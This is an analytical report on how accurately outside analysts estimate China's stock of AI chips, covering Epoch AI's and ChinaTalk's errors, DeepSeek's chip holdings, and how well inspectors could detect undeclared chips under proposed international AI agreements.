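Epoch AI already knew Nvidia's Hopper figure and adjusted its model to fit, so the close match between the two is not an independent test. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025. Fixing the bug pushed its Hopper count above Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, which brought the count back to almost what it had been before the fix.

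Without such adjustments, the error could have been much larger. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hoppers. Huang's figures imply an average price of $25,000, close to the price in most press and analyst reports for 2024 and 2025. At that price, $126 billion would buy 5 million chips, 26% more than Nvidia sold. Some of the revenue may have come from servers or from the L40, a cheaper chip that Epoch AI doesn't count separately.

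The Blackwell comparison is a better test because Epoch AI left that gap unexplained rather than adjusting its prices to close it. Rounding can't explain the whole gap. If Huang rounded to the nearest million dies, Nvidia had sold at least 2.75 million chips, still more than Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hoppers. At $28,000 per Hopper and $38,000 per Blackwell, moving the revenue from the 300,000 surplus Hoppers to Blackwells would add about 220,000 Blackwells, roughly half of the gap. Epoch AI's Blackwell prices may also be too high, perhaps because Nvidia sold more of the cheaper versions than it assumed. Prices 15% lower would close the whole gap.

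An error of 15% is within Epoch AI's usual range of uncertainty. For A100s sold in early 2022, for example, its 90% interval runs from 23% below the median to 30% above. But Huang excluded China from both totals, so the comparison doesn't directly test the counts of A800s, H800s or H20s.

### Errors that the estimators found themselves

Epoch AI's data on chip ownership lists the largest owners by name and groups everyone else under "Other", which Epoch calculates by subtracting the named owners' chips from the total. According to the dataset's *Changelog* (2026), Epoch didn't properly subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips until 15 April 2026, so the same chips appeared under both Oracle and "Other". This added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to the worldwide total.

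Epoch AI's sales dataset covered the same hardware and had a lower total, so comparing the estimate with it would have revealed the mistake without new evidence about chips.

A 5% error in the worldwide total is more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China. That is a serious problem for estimating China's stock by subtracting the chips known to be elsewhere from the world total. If the true remainder were 1.8 million H100e, the same error could produce an estimate of 2.8 million.

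Epoch AI also revised its estimate for Google's TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for itself, three weeks after first publishing it. Experts had advised that production switched to newer models faster than Epoch AI had assumed. The estimated number of chips rose by only 5%, but their estimated computing power rose by 36%. Google had not disclosed a total, so the new figures could also be wrong. The revision still shows that an estimate can be close on the number of chips but far off on their computing power. Estimates of smuggled computing power have the same weakness, because they depend on what share of the smuggled chips are Blackwells.

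### ChinaTalk's revision after an indictment

ChinaTalk first estimated that smugglers brought 240,000 H100e into China in 2025. After the Supermicro indictment, it raised a lower bound in its simulation, and the median rose to 312,000, with a 90% interval of 176,000 to 565,000. Its article doesn't give the earlier interval.

The jump alone doesn't prove that the earlier interval was wrong. If that interval had the same proportions as the new one, it ran from about 135,000 to 435,000, and 312,000 was well within it. With a typical skewed distribution, the old simulation would have implied about a 23% chance that the true number was above 312,000. Medians often move that far when important new evidence appears.

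The lower end is harder to defend. Epoch AI counts about 141,000 H100e in the servers covered by the indictment, slightly more than the entire reconstructed lower bound. Some of those servers may have moved in 2024 or never reached China, but a simulation that allowed for undiscovered schemes of this size would probably have given little weight to totals near 135,000.

If an estimator expects more indictments, the median should already include the chips those cases are likely to reveal. New cases would raise the estimate when they were larger than expected, and long periods without any would lower it. ChinaTalk's median rose by 72,000 H100e because of one case. Four more cases with the same effect would raise it to 600,000 H100e, above the top of the current interval. At least two more allegations have since emerged, one against the owner of Earthmade and one against a network around Megaspeed.

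Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024 was also far above their forecast from the year before. Repeated upward revisions are less likely to be bad luck than a single one, and they suggest that analysts have tended to underestimate undiscovered smuggling.

### DeepSeek's chips

In January 2025, *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, which it shared with its parent, High-Flyer. The estimate had no uncertainty interval. DeepSeek had said it trained its V3 model on H800s, and Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* contrasted the 50,000 with the 2,048 chips DeepSeek reported using.

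The two numbers are compatible because 2,048 is the number of chips used in one training run and 50,000 is an estimate of all the chips held. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for V3, which would have taken 2,048 chips about 57 days. During that time, the other chips could have been used to run models for users, test ideas for later models or support High-Flyer's trading.

CSIS gives the breakdown behind the larger figure, which Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, attributed to anonymous industry sources.

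| Chips | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| All Hoppers | 50,000 | 24,500 |
| A100, held separately | 10,000 | 3,200 |
| H800s used to train V3 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

The 50,000 Hoppers attributed to DeepSeek are equivalent to only about 25,000 H100s, because most of them are H20s. Patel and colleagues warned against reading the figure as 50,000 H100s, as some commentators had. They also wrote that DeepSeek had H20s on order, so it is unclear whether all 30,000 H20s had arrived.

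SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost $1.6 billion, but this doesn't confirm the number of chips, because the firm probably calculated the cost from the chip count. At about $35,000 for each H100 or H800 in a server, $25,000 for each A100 and $21,500 for each H20, the chips in the table would cost almost exactly $1.6 billion. Patel and colleagues were confident only that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on hardware. At the same average cost per chip, $500 million would pay for about 18,500 chips.

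The evidence on V3 favours DeepSeek's account. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who pointed out that many features of the model's design make sense for chips with limited network bandwidth, such as the H800. The design doesn't show which other chips the company owns, and DeepSeek would have a reason to hide any H100s, since US law has never allowed their sale to China.

Some Chinese news outlets claimed that DeepSeek trained its next model, R1, on H100s, and The Information later reported smuggled chips at DeepSeek. Neither gave a total for the company, so these reports don't confirm or correct the 50,000 figure.

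The chip count for a single training run is therefore useful mainly as a minimum for a company's stock. If the estimate of 50,000 chips is right, an analyst who took 2,048 as DeepSeek's stock would underestimate it by a factor of 24 in chips and 12 in H100e.

### What the errors can calibrate

These cases are too few to show how often a 90% interval contains the true number, and most come from Epoch AI, which publishes its corrections. Other estimators may have made similar mistakes without reporting them. The cases still give a rough idea of how large an error to expect from each method.

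| Method | Test | Error | Use in estimates for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue divided by price | Nvidia's totals outside China | −15% for Blackwells; perhaps +26% for Hoppers without fitting | Legal imports |
| Known chips divided by an assumed share | Amazon's Trainium2 total | +79% | Epoch AI's diversion model |
| Capacity for a key production step | Later estimate of Trainium2 deliveries | Close to zero | Huawei's production |
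| Number of sellers times sales per seller | None | Unknown | Epoch AI's resale model; Grunewald and Fist |

**Legal imports.** The revenue method has the best record, and ChinaTalk's interval for legal imports, 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, is consistent with that record, although its lower end looks slightly too high. The true number would be about 540,000 if the estimate of 460,000 were 15% too low, and about 365,000 if it were 26% too high.

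Epoch AI's Trainium2 estimate is the closest parallel to its diversion model for smuggled chips. Epoch AI divided the number of chips at known sites by the share of all Trainium2 chips it thought those sites held, much as it divides the number of chips in known smuggling cases by a detection rate. It had much better evidence for Trainium2, including satellite images of two very large sites and publicity from the chips' owner. Smugglers try to hide their chips, so the error for smuggled chips is likely to be larger.

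If ChinaTalk's median for the number of chips smuggled in 2025 were off by as much as the Trainium2 estimate was, the true number would be about 175,000 or 557,000 H100e, depending on the direction of the error. Those are almost exactly the ends of ChinaTalk's 90% interval, so ChinaTalk gives only about a 10% chance to an error at least that large. That is too low, given that Epoch AI made such an error in an easier case. The interval from Epoch AI's diversion model, 180,000 to 1.6 million for 2024 and 2025 together, allows for an error of about a factor of three in either direction and seems more realistic.

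**Chinese production.** Morgan Stanley's success with Trainium2 is encouraging for estimates of Huawei's output, which also start from production capacity. But analysts know much more about TSMC's factories than about SMIC's, and some of Huawei's dies came from TSMC rather than SMIC. Estimates for Cambricon can be checked directly against its published counts, but Cambricon is a small maker.

Nobody has compared an estimate of smuggled chips with a full count, because no full count exists. The law firm that Megaspeed hired could provide a partial test by counting the company's chips. If all 50,000 missing chips turned up, the simplified version of the diversion model would give about 435,000 H100e instead of 600,000, but the detection rate would still be untested.

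## How large an undeclared stock the estimates could reveal

If China declared its chips, inspectors could question the declaration only if it fell below an outside estimate by more than that estimate's ordinary error. With ChinaTalk's figures as the baseline, China could leave out about 640,000 H100e, more than a third of its estimated stock, and still have an even chance of passing. Inspectors would notice an omission 95% of the time only if it reached about 1.28 million H100e.

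### A test for a declaration

These results come from a simple test, in which u stands for the chips that the government leaves out.

1. The government holds T chips and declares T − u.
2. Outside analysts don't know T. Their estimate is T + e, where e is their error. The errors follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on zero, with a standard deviation of σ.
3. Inspectors subtract the declaration from the estimate, which gives u + e. They can't tell how much of the difference is u and how much is e.
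4. They question the declaration if the difference is more than 1.645σ. Analysts overestimate by that much only 5% of the time, so an honest government, with u = 0, has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm.

The chance that inspectors notice an omission of u is then:

Φ(u/σ − 1.645)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1.645) is 95%. Inspectors therefore have a 50% chance of noticing an omission of 1.645σ and a 95% chance of noticing one of 3.29σ.

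On a bell curve, a 90% interval is also 3.29σ wide. So for any published estimate, inspectors would notice an omission as large as the full width of the 90% interval 95% of the time, and an omission half that large half the time.

### Applying the test to China

Dividing the width of each of ChinaTalk's intervals by 3.29 gives the error for each source of chips.

| Source of chips | 90% interval (H100e) | Error, σ (H100e) | Share of total variance |
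|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000–570,000 | 53,000 | 2% |
| Smuggling | 193,500–1,345,000 | 350,000 | 80% |
| Domestic production | 560,000–1,100,000 | 164,000 | 18% |
| All three | | 390,000 | 100% |

If the three errors are unrelated, their squares add, so the error of the total is √(53,000² + 350,000² + 164,000²), or about 390,000. The last column shows how much each squared error, or variance, contributes to the sum.

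ChinaTalk's three medians add up to about 1.82 million H100e, so inspectors would question any declaration below about 1.17 million.

| H100e left out | Chance that inspectors question the declaration |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 100,000 | 8% |
| 300,000 | 19% |
| 640,000 | 50% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 1.28 million | 95% |

A government that left out 300,000 H100e would pass about 80% of the time. Even a gap of 400,000 H100e between the estimate and the declaration would be weak evidence of cheating, because an honest government would face a gap that large or larger about 15% of the time. China's official computing total for the end of 2025, which converts to about 1.61 million H100e, would pass easily.

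### Why smuggling matters most

The calculation squares each error, so the largest errors account for most of the total. Halving the error for smuggling would reduce the total error from 390,000 to about 246,000 H100e, and inspectors could then detect a gap of 810,000 H100e 95% of the time. Halving the error for legal imports would reduce the total error by less than 3,000 H100e. Studying smuggling would therefore do more to make declarations easier to check than refining estimates of Nvidia's prices.

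The choice of smuggling estimate therefore changes the result a lot. The next table varies only the smuggling interval and keeps ChinaTalk's errors for legal and domestic chips. Its last row uses the wider range that comes from not averaging Epoch AI's two smuggling models.

| Smuggling interval (H100e) | Total error | Gap noticed half the time | Gap noticed 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, 194,000–1.3 million | 390,000 | 640,000 | 1.28 million |
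| Epoch AI, 290,000–1.6 million | 434,000 | 710,000 | 1.43 million |
| Epoch AI's models without averaging, 200,000–1.9 million | 545,000 | 900,000 | 1.79 million |

With the most cautious interval, inspectors could be 95% sure of noticing an omission only if China left out almost its entire estimated stock.

### Skewed and related errors

ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate is skewed, unlike a bell curve. The true number could be about 890,000 H100e above the median but only about 260,000 below it. False alarms happen only when the estimate is too high, so inspectors could safely question smaller gaps than a bell curve suggests. The domestic estimate is skewed the other way, which partly offsets this effect.

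With skewed curves fitted to ChinaTalk's medians and intervals, inspectors would notice a gap of roughly 450,000 half the time, compared with 640,000 on a bell curve. But the gap would still have to be roughly 1.3 million for them to notice it 95% of the time, because they would have to allow for the estimate being far too low.

Correlated errors make the test weaker. An analyst who tends to overlook hidden supply might underestimate both smuggling and Huawei's output. Analysts who didn't know about the dies from TSMC, for example, would have underestimated Huawei's output. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the total error would rise to about 487,000, and the gap that would be noticed 95% of the time would rise to 1.6 million.

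ChinaTalk's own range for all the computing available to China, 1.8 million to 4.8 million, is even more cautious. It matches the sums of the lower and upper ends of ChinaTalk's four intervals, including the one for chips rented abroad. Adding the ends this way treats the errors as perfectly correlated. For the three sources inside China, the total error would then be 567,000, and a gap would have to reach 1.87 million, slightly more than the whole stock, to be noticed 95% of the time.

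### Declaring chips by model and origin

If a government declares only its total number of chips, it can leave out some well-documented chips and hide the omission within the uncertainty about smuggled ones. If it declared the number from each source separately, inspectors could compare each number with the estimate for that source.

| Line of the declaration | Gap noticed half the time (H100e) | Gap noticed 95% of the time (H100e) |
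|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 88,000 | 175,000 |
| Domestic production | 270,000 | 540,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 580,000 | 1.15 million |
| One combined total | 640,000 | 1.28 million |

If a government did not declare 175,000 H100e of legally imported chips, inspectors would notice 95% of the time if legal imports were listed separately, but only 12% of the time if inspectors had just the combined total.

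Listing each chip model separately would help further. A stock of 175,000 H100e is equivalent to about 1.17 million H20s, most of the H20s that China bought. But inspectors would notice 550,000 missing H20s 95% of the time, if we treat the range of 1.24 million to 1.79 million H20s, which comes from varying Nvidia's price, as a 90% interval. Counting by model would also avoid the uncertainty in converting Huawei's chips into H100e.

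A chip's model often shows whether it was smuggled. Any H100s or B200s in China must have been smuggled, while A100s and H200s could be legal or smuggled.

If inspectors tested three lines separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest government would have a 14% chance of failing at least one test. Inspectors could bring this back to 5% by requiring stronger evidence of a gap in each test, but that would raise the detectable gap for legal imports from 175,000 to about 200,000 H100e.

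A government that wanted to cheat would also leave out the chips that are hardest to check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a rational violator cheats where it is least likely to be caught, so a set of checks is only about as strong as its weakest one. For chips in China, the weakest check is the smuggling line. If the government left out 300,000 H100e of smuggled chips, inspectors would notice 22% of the time with a separate line for smuggling and 19% of the time with a combined total.

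### Using proven cases as a floor

Inspectors can check a declaration against court cases, without a model, and reject it if it lists fewer smuggled chips than the courts have established. The minimum number it must list depends on what the inspectors accept as proof.

| Evidence accepted | Minimum smuggled into China (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Hao Global plea deal | 1,776 |
| The same, plus the arrivals that prosecutors specify in the Supermicro case | about 31,000 |
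| Every alleged or missing chip in Epoch AI's table | 282,000 |

Only the figure in the first row is safe to use as a floor today. Epoch AI describes its own total as "neither a ceiling nor a floor", because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. Convictions in the Supermicro case could raise the floor to tens of thousands.

The floor is only about 0.4% of ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling, so a government could meet it by declaring 2,000 smuggled H100s. It would mainly help detect a government that denied having any. Even then, the government could claim the chips had broken or left the country since they arrived, unless the agreement required proof.

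Chinese sources provide higher floors for other chips. Huawei said it had deployed 1,000 super-nodes by September 2026. If these are full-sized and in China, they contain at least 384,000 Ascend 910Cs, and a declaration of fewer 910Cs for that month would then conflict with Huawei's announcement.

Checking serial numbers would be a much stronger test, and it would not require an estimate of the total. Suppose inspectors know the serial numbers of 30 chips that are in China, and the government has left a random 10% of its chips off the list. The chance that all 30 appear on the list is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so inspectors would find at least one unlisted chip about 96% of the time.

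Some of these serial numbers may already be available. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly put serial-number stickers on non-working replicas to replace servers they had already sent to China (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). If the stickers carry the real servers' numbers, they identify servers that China's list should include. Gigabyte has also traced the rack of Blackwells in Shanghai by its serial numbers.

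But a government would list chips from schemes that had become public and leave out those it believed nobody knew about, so the missing chips would not be a random selection. Inspectors would therefore have to keep their numbers secret and would need some from schemes that had not been exposed.

### Comparison with treaty limits

Proposed agreements concern quantities far smaller than the gaps that outside estimates could reveal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft treaty with the lowest limit. The treaty would require governments to register every cluster of more than 16 H100e and would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop AI development from going much further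 until researchers know how to make it safe.

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the RAND research institute, focus instead on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They suggest that a limit in the hundreds of thousands of chips might make an agreement more practical, since the largest AI projects were already near that scale in early 2025.

| Limit or use | Chips or H100e | How many times this fits into 640,000 |
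|---|---|---|
| Largest unregistered cluster, Scher and colleagues | 16 | 40,000 |
| Chips that DeepSeek reported using to train V3 | 2,048 | about 310 |
| Site that could join others in a large training run, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 5,000 | 128 |
| Smallest site that intelligence services could probably find, Scher and colleagues | about 10,000 | 64 |
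| Possible higher limit, Baker and colleagues | hundreds of thousands | a few |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the training limit, 1,000 would take 12 days and 100,000 would take just under three hours. At the same rate, one-twentieth of a 640,000-chip gap, or 32,000 chips, would reach it in about nine hours if the chips were linked together.

Even if analysts knew exactly how many chips were smuggled, errors in the estimates of legal and domestic chips would mean that an undeclared stock would have to reach about 570,000 H100e before inspectors could detect it 95% of the time. That is enough for nearly 280 simultaneous training runs like V3's.

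Scher and colleagues argue that the old stock will not matter less as countries acquire many more chips, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A hidden stock of 640,000 H100e could do the same training whether it was a third of China's chips or a tenth, though older chips would gradually break down.

### What the proposals leave to inspections and chip records

None of these proposals depends on an outside estimate accurate enough to count chips. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to establish the location and size of other countries' clusters before an agreement begins. They also say that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but they use that range as a reason to monitor the black market, not as a number that China's declaration must match.

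Under the draft, each government would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, listing the location, model, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and would then update it at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a government could not explain missing chips by simply claiming to have scrapped them.

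Registration would begin with the largest sites.

| Time since the agreement began | Clusters that authorities should have found |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 H100e |
| Day 10 | Over 1,000 |
| Day 100 | Over 100 |
| Year 2 | Over 16 |

Scher and colleagues expect this order to bring most chips under monitoring quickly, because a few large sites hold most of them. Their evidence is data about known AI supercomputers, which can't show how a government would distribute chips it wanted to hide. It might spread them among many small sites.

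To find unregistered chips, the draft relies on several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. A country's own authorities would see the full records, while foreign inspectors might check only samples. Smuggled chips would appear in these records under the wrong buyer. But if Malaysia and Singapore also submitted registers, inspectors could look for chips that were sold to companies there but appeared in no register. This comparison would not need a detection rate, but it would not show where the missing chips were.

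US export records alone can't reveal an undeclared stock. Avellar and Grunewald note that government filings show cumulative shipments, not what a site currently holds, and that smugglers can forge documents. They propose measuring how quickly a chip responds to trusted servers in known places, which sets a maximum distance between the chip and each server. That would work for installed chips but reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

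*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a chip registry and physical inspections of a random sample of the listed chips. It calls public estimates of existing chips "often very uncertain" and says new chips are much easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Baker and colleagues would also take a random sample of chips and check who has held each one since it was made. They consider existing chips a challenge, though inspectors might be able to trace many of them after the fact.

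Sampling listed chips shows whether they exist and are where the government says they are, but it can't reveal chips the government never listed. To find unlisted chips, both Scher and colleagues and Baker and colleagues turn to intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers, whose effectiveness is hard to express as a number of chips.

### Declaring a figure that fits the estimates

The detection chances above assume that the government doesn't know how wrong the estimate is. If analysts publish their estimate first, the government can compare it with its own count and calculate how much it can safely hide. With a published estimate of 1.82 million H100e and a 5% false-alarm rate, it only has to declare slightly more than 1.17 million to be sure of passing the test. If it had 2.4 million, it could hide about 1.2 million.

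This is a serious weakness. It means that a published estimate does less to detect undeclared chips than to set a minimum that a government must declare. The minimum still has some value, because a government with 1.8 million H100e would have to open about 1.17 million of them to inspection, whereas without any outside estimate it could declare 500,000.

Inspectors could reduce the problem by keeping the estimate they use secret, but other countries would then have to trust an accusation they couldn't check. Baker and colleagues see a similar trade-off in tests of AI models, where showing a government the questions in advance could help it cheat.

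A declaration also has to fit evidence that emerges later. ChinaTalk raised its smuggling estimate for 2025 by 72,000 H100e after one indictment. Another increase of that size would raise the minimum to about 1.25 million if the error stayed the same, and a declaration of 1.18 million would then be too low. A government could reduce this risk by declaring more chips at the start, but it would then have fewer hidden.

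A false declaration is even harder to fit to the evidence if it must list chips by model and serial number. A government can choose a plausible total from a published interval, but it can't look up which serial numbers inspectors already know.

### Honest declarations that look false

Inspectors can reduce false alarms by ignoring larger gaps, but they then miss more real omissions.

| Chance of a false alarm | Gap that inspectors ignore (H100e) | Omission noticed 95% of the time (H100e) |
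|---|---|---|
| 20% | 330,000 | 970,000 |
| 10% | 500,000 | 1.14 million |
| 5% | 640,000 | 1.28 million |
| 1% | 910,000 | 1.55 million |

Even a 5% false-alarm rate could cause trouble in an agreement with many countries. If 20 honest countries were each tested at that rate, and the errors were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

The true rate of false alarms could also be much higher than 5%, because that figure assumes analysts judge their own uncertainty correctly. If their errors were typically 1.5 times as large as they thought, the rate would be 14%, and if they were twice as large, it would be 21%. Amazon's disclosed number of Trainium2s, for example, was well below the range that Epoch AI had considered plausible, so a country in Amazon's position could have failed the test despite telling the truth.

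How much an alarm proves depends on how likely cheating was before the test. Suppose inspectors thought there was a 10% chance that the government had hidden 640,000 H100e and a 90% chance that it was honest. There would then be a 5% chance that the government had cheated and would fail the test, and a 4.5% chance that it was honest and would fail anyway. After an alarm, the chance of cheating would be about 53%, far too low to justify a penalty. A pass would also prove little, lowering the chance only from 10% to about 5.5%.

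An alarm is therefore better used as a reason to ask questions. When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then running a focused investigation, and then making more intrusive checks on the point in doubt. Inspectors would consider temporary shutdowns of computing clusters or partial penalties only after these steps.

Whether a government that had declared all its chips could prove it would depend on which part of the estimate was wrong. If analysts had overestimated Huawei's output, China could show inspectors SMIC's wafer records and the number of chips that failed in packaging. It would have more trouble proving that smuggled chips had never arrived. The best evidence of that might be in another country, since analysts would have to lower their estimate for China if Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips were found in Malaysia.
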